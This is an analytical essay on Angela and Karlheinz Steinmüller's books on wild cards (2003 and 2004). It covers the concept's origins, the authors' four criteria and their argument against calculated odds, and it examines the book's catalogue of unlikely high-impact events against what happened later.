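# Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller on wild cards: Ungezähmte Zukunft (2003) and Wild Cards (2004)

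## The two books and the idea they took up

In futures research, a wild card is a possible future event that people judge unlikely but that would have far-reaching effects, such as the collapse of the world's currency system or the arrival of a cheap and effective drug against AIDS. Angela and Karlheinz Steinmüller, a German couple who write science fiction together, published a book about such events. It came out in two editions, *Ungezähmte Zukunft* ("Untamed Future") in 2003 and *Wild Cards: Wenn das Unwahrscheinliche eintritt* ("Wild Cards: When the Improbable Happens") in 2004. The Steinmüllers argue that wild cards limit forecasting, because a single one can break a trend that has held for decades, but that people can still prepare for them. They also catalogue several dozen imagined events, from a world financial crash to robots as friends.

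### The authors and their two editions

Karlheinz Steinmüller trained as a physicist and Angela Steinmüller as a mathematician. They made their name in East Germany, where they came first in a 1989 poll of the country's most popular science fiction authors. The stories in *Warmzeit* (2022), the first volume of their collected works, have copyright dates from 1977 onwards. Karlheinz later worked professionally in futures research, first at the Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung, a futures research office in Gelsenkirchen, and then at Z_punkt, a foresight consultancy. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to help people make decisions in the present.

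The two occupations share a working method. Aharon Hauptman and Karlheinz Steinmüller, in *Surprising Scenarios*, describe both the wild card and the science fiction story as thought experiments that start from "What if…". The writer changes one thing about the known world and works out what would follow. They add that foresight needs a methodically controlled imagination and has no use for daydreams or incoherent fantasies. Readers have disagreed about how well the combination of occupations serves the Steinmüllers. Stephan Bröchler (2000), in *Vergangene Zukünfte – Zukunftspfade aus der Gegenwart*, a review of an earlier book of theirs, thought that readers gained from the combination because the Steinmüllers presented their futures with scientific solidity and literary appeal. Jutta Weber (2014), in *Wild Cards. Imagination als Katastrophenprävention*, counts the 2004 book among the popular-science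 works that built up the theme, and puts an exclamation mark in brackets after the words "science fiction authors".

Bröchler reviewed *Visionen 1900 2000 2100*, a chronicle from 1999 with a small story of the future for every year of two centuries. The Steinmüllers had already included a few wild cards in it, among them a worldwide epidemic and an ecological disaster, to widen the range of possible developments. Their book on wild cards is a separate work. Gerling Akademie Verlag in Munich published it as *Ungezähmte Zukunft* in 2003, and Murmann in Hamburg published the updated and extended edition in 2004, according to the Steinmüllers' contents list for *Wild Cards* (2004). The first edition quickly found an audience. The Steinmüllers' page on *Wenn das Unwahrscheinliche eintritt* (2004) reports that the Swiss company getAbstract chose *Ungezähmte Zukunft* as one of the twenty best business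 books of 2003, and that the Robert Jungk Library in Salzburg, which specialises in questions of the future, ranked it second among that year's books on the subject.

The 2004 edition has two parts. The first, which the contents list labels simply "Introduction", holds the theory in nine chapters. After an opening on disasters and broken trends come the basics of the concept, the "life cycle" of a wild card, the management of disruptive events, attempts at a classification, and the relation of wild cards to chaos and risk. A chapter on alternative history asks what one can learn from the wild cards of the past, and the last two deal with the place of wild cards in futures research and with practical experience. The second part is the catalogue, under six headings:

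| Heading in the catalogue | Number of titles |
|---|---|
| Innovation | 11 |
| Economy and finance | 11 |
| Politics | 12 |
| Values, lifestyles, consumption | 9 |
| Population and health | 8 |
| Environment | 7 |

That makes 58 titles, although the authors' own description speaks of 55 wild cards.

### The tools of forecasting

In *Prognosen von gestern, Überraschungen von heute* (2004), the introduction to the second edition, the Steinmüllers begin by listing the methods that futures researchers had developed over half a century: projections for the economy and politics, Delphi studies of future technologies, procedures for town and regional planning, computer simulations of the world's climate, and estimates of the risks from natural disasters and industrial accidents.

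Trend projection is the simplest of these. The forecaster takes a development that has held for some time and extends it forward. If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year, it will be 1.02²⁰, or about 1.49, times its present size in twenty years. This assumes that the growth rate and whatever produces it will stay the same. If a crisis along the way destroys a tenth of output and growth then resumes at the old rate, the economy ends at about 1.34 times its starting size, and the projection is 11 per cent too high. If the crisis also lowers the growth rate, the error widens every year. The Steinmüllers think that most people picture the future this way, as a continuation of the present with one or three per cent growth and the same underlying structures.

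A Delphi survey relies on experts, whereas a projection relies on past figures. The organisers send a panel a questionnaire, asking, for instance, in which year a certain technology will come into general use. The panellists answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and may then revise their estimates. The organisers repeat this for one or more further rounds. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful panellist from swaying the others. The result is usually a middle estimate with a range around it, and an event that nearly all the panellists think improbable will hardly show in it.

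A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future. Instead of relying on a single forecast, planners usually compare several scenarios. They pick the factors that matter most and are least certain, combine them in different but consistent ways, and ask how a plan would fare in each case. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) describes how researchers use positive and negative scenarios and simulation models, and add disruptive factors through what it calls the wild card method. Its example of an economic wild card is a breakdown of the global financial system. Karlheinz Steinmüller has since written that it is important to include wild cards in scenario studies and even more important to explore them independently, in a paper introduced by *Preparing for the Unpredictable*, a notice on the authors' website.

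### Forecasts that failed

The Steinmüllers ask why so many forecasts fail when so many methods are available, and they lead up to the question with two examples. One is the 1960s, which they call a good time for bold designs. People then imagined a future in which cars ran on nuclear power, people settled on the sea floor and flew to the moon for the weekend, medicine had abolished most diseases, and better farming had ended hunger. Households and factories would run themselves, leaving everyone free to stroll the boulevards in brightly coloured synthetic fabrics. China would be the strongest economic power, with the Soviet Union close behind. Herman Kahn, an American strategist and the leading futurologist of the time, had a book whose German title was *Ihr werdet es erleben* ("You will live to see it"), to which the Steinmüllers reply that we did not.

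Their other example was only a few years old when they wrote. In the late 1990s the "New Economy" of internet and mobile telephone companies seemed to promise a life in which people would work from home, study in global libraries all their lives and amuse themselves in virtual realities. Traffic would move to the data highway, and share prices would rise for ever. Some futurologists predicted a "long boom", an endless upswing. Then the Neuer Markt, the Frankfurt stock exchange's segment for young growth companies, crashed, and dozens of internet firms went bankrupt.

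The two examples are uneven as evidence. The picture of the 1960s is a collage, and the Steinmüllers do not trace its separate visions to Kahn or to anyone else. Most of these visions failed without a wild card. Nuclear cars, for example, stayed off the road because the idea was poor from the start. The Steinmüllers half concede this when they remark that atomic power may not be the best answer to road traffic, that hunger has other causes besides weak farming, and that companies ought to make a profit now and then. A more sober forecaster could have avoided these errors of judgement without any theory of surprise. Kahn himself described his baseline projections as "surprise-free" and knew that a future without surprises would itself be surprising.

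The forecast about China and the Soviet Union supports their case better, in a way they could not have fully seen in 2004. China has since become the world's largest economy by purchasing power, so the forecasters of the 1960s were more early than wrong about China. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the Steinmüllers treat the collapse of the Eastern bloc as a standard case of a wild card. Working from home has also become much more common since they mocked it. Whether a forecast looks right depends on the year in which one checks it, and the end of the boom remains the clearest failure on their list.

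Their own explanation is that futures research has a blind spot. Statisticians supply masses of figures to extrapolate, and politicians and company directors plan for the next upswing. Then the economy stumbles, terrorists strike, or a flood upsets budgets and thousands of personal plans. Their first readers had recently lived through such events. Within hours, the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made real what the Steinmüllers describe as a phantasm of a few American futures researchers and science fiction writers. In August 2002 a flood did immense damage in Germany. The Steinmüllers estimate that events large enough to make people rethink the general course of the world happen about once in ten years, while lesser shocks to a government or an industry happen practically every day. They give no count to support either figure, and the second is hard to reconcile with the idea that wild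 cards are improbable, unless each event is considered separately.

*Wild Cards in Podcasts*, another notice on the Steinmüllers' website, reports that the Bavarian public broadcaster interviewed Karlheinz Steinmüller for a podcast in December 2025. The first question was why experts so often issue forecasts that soon prove false, the same puzzle that opens the book.

### Where the concept came from

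The Steinmüllers trace the concept of the wild card to a 1992 report, *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*, by three institutes: BIPE Conseil in Issy-les-Moulineaux near Paris, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, and the Institute for the Future in Menlo Park, California. They think it was no accident that the idea arose in the 1990s, a decade of rapid change.

The three institutes defined a wild card as a future development or event with a "relatively low probability ..." and "a likely high impact on the conduct of business". This loose definition covers slow developments as well as single events, sets no threshold for probability or impact, and does not say what the probability is low relative to. The phrase "the conduct of business" shows that the institutes had companies in mind, and for a company a shock that ruins one market may matter as much as a war.

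The name is American and comes from card games, where a wild card is the joker. The Steinmüllers also compare wild cards to the event cards in Monopoly, which can send a player to jail without warning, and to the wild cards in tennis, which organisers use to let little-known young players into a tournament to stir up the field. German futures researchers often prefer a drier term, *überraschendes Störereignis* or "disruptive surprise event", which stresses the disturbance to the normal course of events and to painstakingly worked-out trends. The Monopoly comparison suits the book well up to a point. A player could read every event card before the game, but readers of a catalogue of imagined events cannot know how many possible events it leaves out.

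Some German writers credit the term to John L. Petersen, an American futurist and the head of the Arlington Institute. But the 1992 report came five years before Petersen's *Out of the Blue*, which his own institute published in 1997, according to a reading list at the foresight website Shaping Tomorrow. A commercial edition followed in 1999. Petersen made the idea known around the world and also changed it. The Arlington Institute's *Wild Cards*, a text adapted from his book, defines wild cards as events of low probability and extremely high impact with four shared characteristics. They are global in scope and directly affect the human condition; they can disrupt, for good or ill; they are beyond the control of any single institution, group or person; and they move fast.

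This is a much narrower class than the three institutes'. A scandal that wrecks one industry could qualify under the institutes' 1992 definition but would fail Petersen's first condition. So would one of the Steinmüllers' own examples, in which the German government sells the motorways to an operator who then charges far too high a toll. That event is national, and a single institution could bring it about or prevent it. On this point the Steinmüllers follow the older, wider usage. They hold that what counts as far-reaching depends on the problem being studied, and they accept wild cards whose effects stay mostly within one industry.

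### What the Steinmüllers found missing

By the time the Steinmüllers wrote, further publications had followed the 1992 report, and lists of wild cards were circulating on the internet. The Steinmüllers thought there was still no proper theory of wild cards and no advice on how to deal with them in practice. The second claim is somewhat overstated, because Petersen had already tried to give such advice. In the subtitle of his book, he promises to show readers how to anticipate profound change and respond to it.

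They argue for practical advice by describing how people behave without it. One common reaction is denial, with people saying that nothing has happened so far, that it is outside their responsibility, that these are abstract fantasies, or that there is nothing anyone can do. Their example of the opposite reaction, frantic activity, is the end of 1999. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so their clocks might jump from 1999 back to 1900. Companies and public authorities had their systems checked. A minority expected technical civilisation to break down, or even hoped for it. Emergency generators sold unusually well in Germany, and army rations sold out overnight in the United States.

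The breakdown did not happen. The Steinmüllers partly credit the precautions, and they take the episode as a sign that people can sometimes achieve something against such a threat. The example is awkward to build on because nobody can observe what the computers would have done if left unchecked, and a successful precaution looks much the same afterwards as a false alarm. Anyone who advises companies or governments on wild cards faces the same difficulty.

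The Steinmüllers claim to offer only a "rudimentary" theory. They start from the 1992 definition, which they think points in the right direction but needs some clarification. But they go further than clarifying it, objecting that the three institutes borrowed both criteria, low probability and large consequences, from risk analysis and so missed what matters most, which is how a wild card changes the way people see the world.

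## What makes an event a wild card, and why such events limit prediction

The Steinmüllers describe wild cards by four criteria: they break a continuity, they are improbable, they have far-reaching effects, and they surprise people. The Steinmüllers admit that all four are more or less subjective, because nobody has an objective way to measure them.

### The four criteria

A wild card produces a future that differs noticeably from the present. Strictly speaking it is a single grave event, but the Steinmüllers also allow chains of events, and they doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between the two. Usually hidden processes build up to a wild card, as stress in the ground builds up to an earthquake. Whether it looks like a single event depends on the observer. A cultural historian may see the collapse of the Soviet empire as one sudden disturbance, while firms that traded with the East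 experienced a long and partly chaotic process. The German media reduced the collapse to the opening of the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989.

The Steinmüllers' example of a chain of events is BSE, or mad cow disease. Reports of sick cattle and government countermeasures, some minor and some major, together shook consumers' trust, farming and the food markets in Britain and Germany. British vets identified the disease in 1986, the British government announced a probable link to a fatal human brain disease in 1996, and Germany found its first case in a native-born cow in 2000. By then German farmers and ministers had had fourteen years' notice, so it is hard to call the chain a break. If it still counts as one, the break was mostly in how people reacted.

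A wild card must be improbable, which rules out anything people already expect. Drivers expect motorway jams at the start of the holidays and plan for them, even without knowing where they will be; a holiday journey without jams would be the improbable event. But how probable something looks depends on what a person knows, and when. Bruno Oliveira Silva questioned eleven foresight specialists by letter for a Lisbon master's dissertation, *Wild Cards: Surveying Extreme Change* (2013). One of them, António Alvarenga, remarked that a severe euro crisis would have been a wild card five or ten years earlier but had since become an ordinary uncertainty.

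A wild card must have far-reaching effects, and these can spread from a single industry. The Steinmüllers imagine a breakthrough that makes fuel cells light and cheap. Hydrogen cars and energy storage in buildings would transform transport and the power industry. Households could then store solar power cheaply, and oil might lose importance, which would alter world politics. The longer such a chain grows, the more factors and feedbacks come into play. This makes the criterion awkward to apply to future events, since classifying one as a wild card requires forecasting its consequences.

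Surprise varies from person to person, and people who know less about a subject can be less surprised. If cold fusion turned out to work after two decades of speculation and irreproducible experiments, it would astonish most physicists, while the average citizen would just see a promising new energy technology. Hauptman and Steinmüller add that an event does not surprise the people who planned it. The Steinmüllers explain surprise with an idea from the philosophy of science, that all observation is "theory-laden". People see things through the concepts they already have and disregard whatever does not fit until they no longer can. Once they have analysed the event, the surprise fades and they feel that they could have known all along.

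### Futurequakes

Risk analysts often multiply the probability of a loss by its size. By this measure, a 1 per cent chance of losing €100 million is as serious as a 10 per cent chance of losing €10 million, because the expected loss is €1 million in both cases. The Steinmüllers object that a wild card has such large effects because it shakes people's frame of reference, the concepts and assumptions they use to interpret events and judge what is normal. An analyst who estimates the loss beforehand has to do so within the old frame.

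The Steinmüllers call an event that changes the frame through which people see the world a *Zukunftsbeben*, or futurequake. They picture expectations of the future as a landscape in which a futurequake levels some peaks of hope or raises them higher, opens new trenches of fear, and reveals connections between formations that had seemed separate. It also changes how people see the past. They go back to warning signs that had made no sense to them and arrange them into a logical sequence leading up to the event. After a while the new frame becomes normal. The Steinmüllers think the change shows in new words, such as "superterrorism", and in new lines of argument. A researcher could test this by counting words in newspapers before and after an event. The Steinmüllers also conclude that wild cards are unprecedented by definition, because a frame can change in a given direction only once.

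Chernobyl is one of the Steinmüllers' two test cases. The 1986 disaster was preceded by the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and by a Soviet catastrophe in the 1950s, which they place in Magnitogorsk but which was probably the 1957 explosion at the Mayak nuclear plant near Kyshtym. They argue that only Chernobyl fundamentally changed how people thought about civilian nuclear power, because it affected large parts of the population. The 1957 explosion fits this argument well, since it released far more radioactivity than the Three Mile Island accident but could not change public thinking while the Soviet government kept it secret.

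The contrast with Harrisburg is weaker. Opponents of a planned nuclear site at Gorleben were already marching on Hanover when the accident happened, and about 100,000 people joined their rally there a few days later. The Steinmüllers write that Chernobyl tipped West German opinion "for good", which implies that it had been tilting before, and they note that leaving nuclear power did not become policy for another decade and a half. France went on building reactors. Chernobyl did change a frame of reference, but mainly in some countries, and in West Germany it completed a change that had already begun.

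The other test case is the murder of John F. Kennedy in 1963. The Steinmüllers argue that it was more than another presidential assassination after Lincoln's and Garfield's (they leave out McKinley, shot in 1901). They suggest that Kennedy would probably not have escalated the war in Vietnam as his successor did. They also argue that his death made him an icon of a different, "better" America, to which Bill Clinton could still appeal decades later, and that it shifted paranoia in American society from communists to the country's own secret services. Historians dispute the claim about Vietnam, which concerns impact in the ordinary sense. The other two claims support the Steinmüllers' point better because they concern the frame of reference.

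The example also shows that whether we can estimate an event's probability depends on how we describe it. Assassins had killed three of the 34 presidents before Kennedy, so an insurer in 1960 could have roughly estimated the risk of another assassination, but nobody could have estimated the risk of one that would make Americans suspect the CIA.

### The argument against calculated odds

The Steinmüllers' case against predicting wild cards comes down to three steps, and a fourth follows for forecasting in general:

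1. People can estimate the probability of an event in advance only if they have a defined frame of reference and experience of similar cases.
2. A wild card breaks the frame of reference.
3. So nobody can calculate the probability of a wild card.
4. A trend projection holds only as long as no wild card intervenes, so nobody can calculate how reliable the projection is either.

Seismologists have watched earthquakes in southern Germany for long enough to know how often each size occurs, so they can venture a forecast, provided that the underlying tectonics do not change. The Steinmüllers write that wild cards are such "tectonic" changes. Their example is the sale of the German motorways. They would bet that no government will ever dare to sell them, but they see no mathematical way to choose between odds of ten to one and a hundred to one against a sale in the next twenty years. If the sale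 did go through, people would quietly raise their estimate of how likely it had been and say that it was bound to happen because the treasury was empty.

Steinmüller (2011), in *Was bedeutet es, in die Zukunft zu schauen?*, a lecture in Bolzano, shows how wild cards can upset projections. In 1965 the physicist Wilhelm Fucks measured the economic power of nations by their steel and electricity output and projected that the Soviet Union would catch up and China would overtake everyone. Steinmüller names China's Cultural Revolution and the Soviet collapse as the wild cards that intervened. He then shows a 2003 Goldman Sachs projection, based on gross domestic product, in which China again overtakes everyone and India catches up, and puts only question marks where the wild cards would go.

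Wild cards still leave a good deal of room for forecasting. In the same lecture, Steinmüller calls population forecasts comparatively good, because today's age structure reflects more than a hundred years of history and changes slowly. His rule of thumb is to look no further ahead than the average age of the population. War, natural disaster or social upheaval can upset even these forecasts.

Step 1 is open to doubt because it treats probability as a matter of past frequencies. Many statisticians treat it as a degree of belief, and on that view a person can assign a probability to anything, as the Steinmüllers do when they talk of betting. They concede that analogies and arguments for and against help a little. Italy's privatisation of its largest motorway operator in 1999, for example, offered an analogy for the sale of Germany's motorways. But hardly anything can correct such an estimate.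 Germany did not sell its motorways in the twenty years after 2004, and this outcome is almost as consistent with odds of ten to one against a sale as with odds of a hundred to one.

Step 2 does not hold for every event that meets the four criteria. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, and a strike would surely shake everyone's view of the world. As with Kennedy, one may be able to calculate the chance of an event without having any idea how likely it is to change the way people see the world. The conclusion is therefore sound only if it is limited to the change of frame and does not cover every unlikely event with large effects.

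### Unlikely singly, likely together

Hauptman and Steinmüller also argue, crediting the 2004 book, that the number of potential wild cards grows the further ahead one looks, since each year adds new ones. The probability that some of them will happen therefore becomes significant, although each remains improbable. They conclude that wild cards will largely shape the future in the long run.

If *n* events are independent and each has probability *p* over some period, the chance that none happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The catalogue has 58 titles, and the two bets on the motorways suggest probabilities of roughly 1 and 10 per cent. If each of the 58 events had a probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁸, or about 44 per cent. At 10 per cent each, it would be 1 − 0.9⁵⁸, or about 99.8 per cent.

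This claim relies on probabilities that the Steinmüllers call unknowable. Karlheinz Steinmüller repeated in his answers to Silva that there are "no benchmarks" for the likelihood of wild cards. Even if the claim needs no exact figures, it needs a minimum probability for each event. If each of the 58 wild cards has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is under 6 per cent, and the book gives no reason to rule out a probability that low.

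The events are not independent either. A financial crash can bring down governments and change how people shop. Suppose that the 58 events fall into six equal-risk groups, and that within each group either all the events happen or none does:

| Chance of each event | All independent | Six groups | All happen together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 44% | 6% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 47% | 10% |

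The figures give the chance of at least one event. The expected number of events is the same in every column, 0.58 in the upper row and 5.8 in the lower. When events are linked, quiet periods are more common and bad periods contain more events, so a planner who assumes independence will expect surprises to be more evenly spaced than they are and prepare too little for several at once.

Past events are firmer support than a sum over invented ones. The Steinmüllers estimated that one world-changing event occurs about every ten years. If such events arrive independently at that average rate, the chance of at least one in twenty years is 1 − e⁻², about 86 per cent, and no one has to know the odds of any particular event. In the Bolzano lecture Steinmüller lists ten that happened between the stock market crash of 1929 and the Japanese disasters of 2011, which fits the estimate. But he chose the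 list himself, and it has no entry between 1929 and 1957, so it omits the Second World War. Anyone who relies on a historical rate also assumes that wild cards as a class occur regularly enough for past counts to be a guide to future ones, even though no one can predict which one will come, or when.

Even if some wild card were certain to happen, that would not show that wild cards largely shape the future. Their effects would have to outweigh those of slow developments such as ageing populations, and Hauptman and Steinmüller do not compare the two. How much wild cards shape the future also depends on how widely one defines the term. Petersen, who reserved it for fast events of global scope, thought the past century had not seen many. He considered the crash of 1929 and the Great Depression probably the last unanticipated event to rock the world significantly. Under the Steinmüllers' wider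 definition, wild cards are common, but many of them, such as an exorbitant motorway toll, would leave most of the world unchanged.

### Gradual changes that people missed

The Finnish futures researcher Elina Hiltunen suspected that many so-called wild cards were not wild cards. In a 2006 article, she sorted fifteen examples from other writers by the speed of the change, a classification reprinted in *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen 2010). She judged seven to be gradual, including the move from horse to car, the move from typewriter to computer, and a doubling of the human life span. She classed four as genuine wild cards: a hurricane that devastates a town, an asteroid or comet impact, the attacks of September 11, and a major stock market crash. She marked the remaining four, including the fall of the Berlin Wall, as both.

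She concludes that most of the examples were more like gradual changes that people could have anticipated well in advance. But she counts only seven of the fifteen as gradual, and gets a majority only by adding the mixed cases. The sample is also small, and she took none of it from the Steinmüllers. Nine of the events still lay wholly in the future, so nobody had yet overlooked them, and their speed was a guess. Still, the criticism clearly applies to BSE.

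Steinmüller raises this objection himself on the Bolzano slide that defines wild cards, where he quotes Hiltunen's question whether an event was a wild card or only "our blindness to existing trends". The earthquake comparison of 2004 already contained a reply, that a slow build-up can end in a sudden break. This is true, and it justifies calling the fall of the Berlin Wall a wild card, though hardly the motor car. But where people could have seen the build-up, their low estimate of the probability was a mistake. Part of the apparent limit on prediction is therefore a lack of attention, which people might reduce by watching more closely for weak signals, the early and ambiguous signs of a change.

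### Black swans and proxies

It seems odd to call an event a surprise if someone can list it in advance. Riel Miller, then head of foresight at UNESCO, made a similar point to Silva. He described wild cards as a fairly small part of preparing for events that people can imagine and usually already know how to model.

The Steinmüllers' criteria allow for a few people to foresee a wild card. Karlheinz Steinmüller told Silva that it must surprise "most people". He thought pandemics were no longer interesting as wild cards because everybody was aware of them, and added that they were not improbable over a long enough period. An event with a 1 per cent chance each year has an 18 per cent chance of happening at least once in twenty years and a 63 per cent chance in a hundred.

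Hauptman and Steinmüller reserve the term "black swan" for "unknown unknowns", events that were on nobody's mental map before they happened and therefore surprise everybody. Nassim Taleb, who made the term famous in 2007, used it more broadly for an extreme event outside normal expectations. In his usage, the same event can be a black swan for one person and not for another, as when a turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. The Steinmüllers treat September 11 as a wild card because, by their account, a few futurists and novelists had imagined something like it, but Taleb could count it as a black swan. Hauptman and Steinmüller also call black swans "unprecedented", the word that the 2004 book applied to wild cards. The two uses of the word are compatible only if the book meant a new change of frame and Hauptman and Steinmüller's later chapter means an event that nobody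 had conceived.

No catalogue can contain a black swan in this strict sense, because anyone who writes an event down has already thought of it. Hauptman and Steinmüller accept this. They reply that the best futurists can do is work with "proxies", invented near-unknowns that give some idea of how strange the future may be. Proxies therefore offer practice for the real surprises rather than a way to anticipate them. Whether the practice helps depends on how closely the proxies resemble events that nobody has thought of, which no one can check beforehand. People invent from the fears and fiction of their own time, so their proxies probably lean towards surprises that are already half familiar. Miller distinguishes two kinds of preparation. A fire exit sign helps only in a fire, but teamwork and good communication help in emergencies that nobody has named. A proxy could be worth having for this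 second, general kind of preparation, even if the invented event never happens.

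## The catalogue of shocks and its use in planning

The second part of *Wild Cards* (2004) consists of invented events for readers to practise with. The Steinmüllers group them into six fields in the contents list.

### The six fields

In some of the innovation entries, a familiar technology takes an unwelcome turn, as in "End of Moore's law" and "Telephoning makes you sick". Others, such as "Anyone can be a telepath" and "E.T.'s calling", could come from the Steinmüllers' science fiction stories. Economy and finance includes expected crises such as a world financial crash, the collapse of the euro and a blackout, but also "Small Change for Developing Countries". Politics, the largest field, includes "Lightning over Kashmir", "The USA on the retreat" and the end of the United Nations, as well as the much less alarming "Brussels speaks Latin".

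The titles under values, lifestyles and consumption include "The androgynous society", "Sleeping is out" and "Return to children, kitchen and church", after the old German formula for a woman's place, *Kinder, Küche, Kirche*. Karlheinz Steinmüller had reason to take such changes seriously, since he assumed that technology and the economy dominate in the short term but that values, norms and cultural tendencies have more influence later. CAP's *Outlining the Future* (1999) reports this assumption in its summary of his talk at a policy research centre in Munich. The population and health entries range from a new plague to a life expectancy of 100. The environmental entries include an asteroid impact, a year of hunger and "Countries under", probably a rough translation of *Land unter*, the North German phrase for land flooded by the sea.

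Many of these events would be welcome, at least to some people. In their introduction, the Steinmüllers point out that events other than disasters also change the world, and cite the peaceful revolution in East Germany. Even the people who went into the streets in autumn 1989 would not have believed a few months earlier that they would have the courage. The catalogue has a German and European slant. Five titles name Europe, the EU, the euro or Brussels, and none names Africa or Latin America.

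### What some of the entries assume

"Your friend, the robot" has a counterpart in the 2011 Bolzano lecture, where Steinmüller called the wild card *Roboter als Gefährten*, "robots as companions". His slide listed the three laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov invented for robots in the 1940s. A robot may not harm a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey people unless that would break the first law; and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Below the laws, Steinmüller asked what effects such robots would have on people. A robot could obey all three laws and still change whom its owner talks to in the evening, so the surprise would be more in people's habits than in the engineering. Part of the premise has since come true without robots, as people have grown attached to chatbots, which have no bodies.

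"End of Moore's law" is the failure of a trend on which whole industries rely. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals, and in 1975 he put the interval at two years. At that rate, the number grows by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in twenty years. If the doubling stops after ten years, the factor is only 2⁵, or 32, and the projection is 32 times too high. A break matters more when the trend is faster. A crisis that destroyed a tenth of output made the projection for a slowly growing economy only 11 per cent too high. The doubling of components slowed during the 2010s, and engineers found other ways to make computers faster. By the test of speed in Hiltunen's *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* (2006), this was a gradual change.

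In the lecture, Steinmüller described the "Vegetarian Revolution" (*Vegetarische Revolution*) in one sentence: after numerous scandals, meat consumption collapses for good. The idea came from the news. The 2004 introduction recounts how BSE and foot-and-mouth disease discredited conventional farming, how inspectors then found pesticides in organic produce, and how hormones turned up in animal feed. The least convincing part is that the collapse is permanent, because consumers often avoid a food during a scandal and come back to it when the headlines stop. Germans eat less meat per head than they did in 2004, but the decline has been slow, and concern for animals and the climate probably contributed more to it than any scandal.

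"Young against old" starts from the ageing of the population, a trend that hardly anyone disputes. In Bolzano, Steinmüller described a possible "age trap", in which an ageing society needs more and more reforms while its voters may accept fewer of them. But he treated a 2007 television drama about an uprising of the old as a scare story. He also showed a demographic forecast from 1932 that had come true, and asked why the welfare system had nevertheless survived. He recommended reforming that system, treating older workers as an opportunity and bringing more women into employment. The wild card is therefore the conflict between generations, which does not follow automatically from ageing.

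### Matches with later events

Several titles now look prophetic, most obviously "World financial crash", but the disaster that the Steinmüllers describe in their introduction differs from the crisis of 2008, which Steinmüller includes in his list of events that changed the future. They describe a collapse of the world's currency system. The 2008 crisis came from American mortgages and the banks that had bet on them, and the dollar rose as frightened investors looked for safety, so a reader who had prepared for the crash by selling dollars would have lost money.

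Judging by their titles, "The new plague" and "Transatlantic Confrontation" were easy for readers to imagine when the first edition of the book came out in 2003. That year SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread from China to some thirty countries, and Germany and France quarrelled with the United States by refusing to support the invasion of Iraq. Both titles also fit later events. "The new plague" seems to match COVID-19, another coronavirus disease, which led to about 15 million more deaths than usual in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate. "Transatlantic Confrontation" fits the tariffs that President Trump put on European goods in 2025 and his threat of more in January 2026 against countries that opposed his plans for Greenland.

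The same goes for other entries:

| Title | Already in the news by 2004 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout | Large power cuts in North America and Italy, 2003 | Spain and Portugal lost power for hours in April 2025 |
| Lightning over Kashmir | Military stand-off between India and Pakistan, 2001–2002 | Four days of fighting in May 2025, without nuclear weapons |
| Tuvalu against the United States | Tuvalu's government threatened to sue over climate change, 2002 | No such judgment; the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' climate duties in July 2025 |
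| Euro collapse | Doubts about the currency since its launch in 1999 | The euro survived the debt crisis, and Bulgaria adopted it in January 2026 |

Many of the entries have not happened. No large asteroid has struck, nobody learns by downloading knowledge, the United Nations still exists, and researchers have not shown that mobile phones make people ill. The Gulf Stream still flows, although oceanographers now study a collapse of the wider Atlantic circulation as a serious risk.

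A forecast can be checked only if it describes the event closely enough for people to agree whether it has occurred, sets a period, and gives some idea of how likely the event is. A title such as "The new plague" alone does none of this, so a later event that matches it does not make it a successful forecast. Some titles also contradict each other, such as "A new baby boom" and "Collapse of fertility", or "Immigration country EU" and "Europe is closing". Europe took in more than a million refugees in 2015 and then tightened its asylum rules, so an admirer of the book could count both of the last two titles as hits.

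It is also odd to count hits in favour of a list of improbable events. If each event had a 1 per cent chance, fewer than one of the 58 should occur on average. If ten or fifteen had occurred, the Steinmüllers would probably have mistaken fairly likely events for unlikely ones.

In Bolzano, Steinmüller proposed judging a forecast by whether it gives people useful orientation, not by whether it comes true. A warning may even be right because the event did not occur. This is a sensible standard for warnings, but it makes failure hard to recognise. The German Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS 2023) uses the term "red swans" for sudden, grave events that people think possible but that never arrive. It traces the term to Gordon Woo in 2011 and gives the millennium bug as the example. Steinmüller put the same bug on his list of events that changed the future, with the comment "sorry, cancelled".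 It belongs there only if the precautions and the fear count as the event. An entry without a date, such as the asteroid strike, can never be classed as a red swan, because it may still happen.

### The test of two scenarios in 1999

The best way to judge whether wild cards are useful is to look at a case where planners used them. CAP reports one from March 1999, five years before the second edition. Karlheinz Steinmüller, then at the Sekretariat für Zukunftsforschung, explained how it had constructed and tested scenarios of the information society for the year 2015.

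The researchers first collected more than a hundred trends, the connections between them, and the strategies important actors might follow. From these they developed two basic scenarios. In the "divided information society", growing social and environmental problems weigh on the economy. In the "sustainable information society", the forces for reform and integration are strong enough to open new prospects and reduce social inequality.

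The researchers then carried out what they called a discontinuity analysis. They inserted wild cards into the two storylines and checked whether the logic of each scenario still held. An event that only made the divided society poorer, for instance, would leave its logic intact. Several wild cards had stronger effects and led to a third scenario, the "populist information society". These included a crash in world financial markets and the failure of the euro, which was then less than three months old. In the third scenario, political tensions divide society and disrupt global supply chains. States close themselves off and look for national, corporatist solutions, in which governments settle economic policy with organised interests at home.

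The wild cards helped the researchers find an assumption that the two original scenarios shared. The scenarios differed over reform and inequality, but both apparently took an open world economy for granted. A company that tested its plans against only these two would have thought itself prepared for good and bad times alike, and would have overlooked how much its suppliers depended on open trade. Wild cards also had a practical advantage over a forecast, because a planner could ask what to do if borders closed without first settling whether the euro or the stock market would be the cause.

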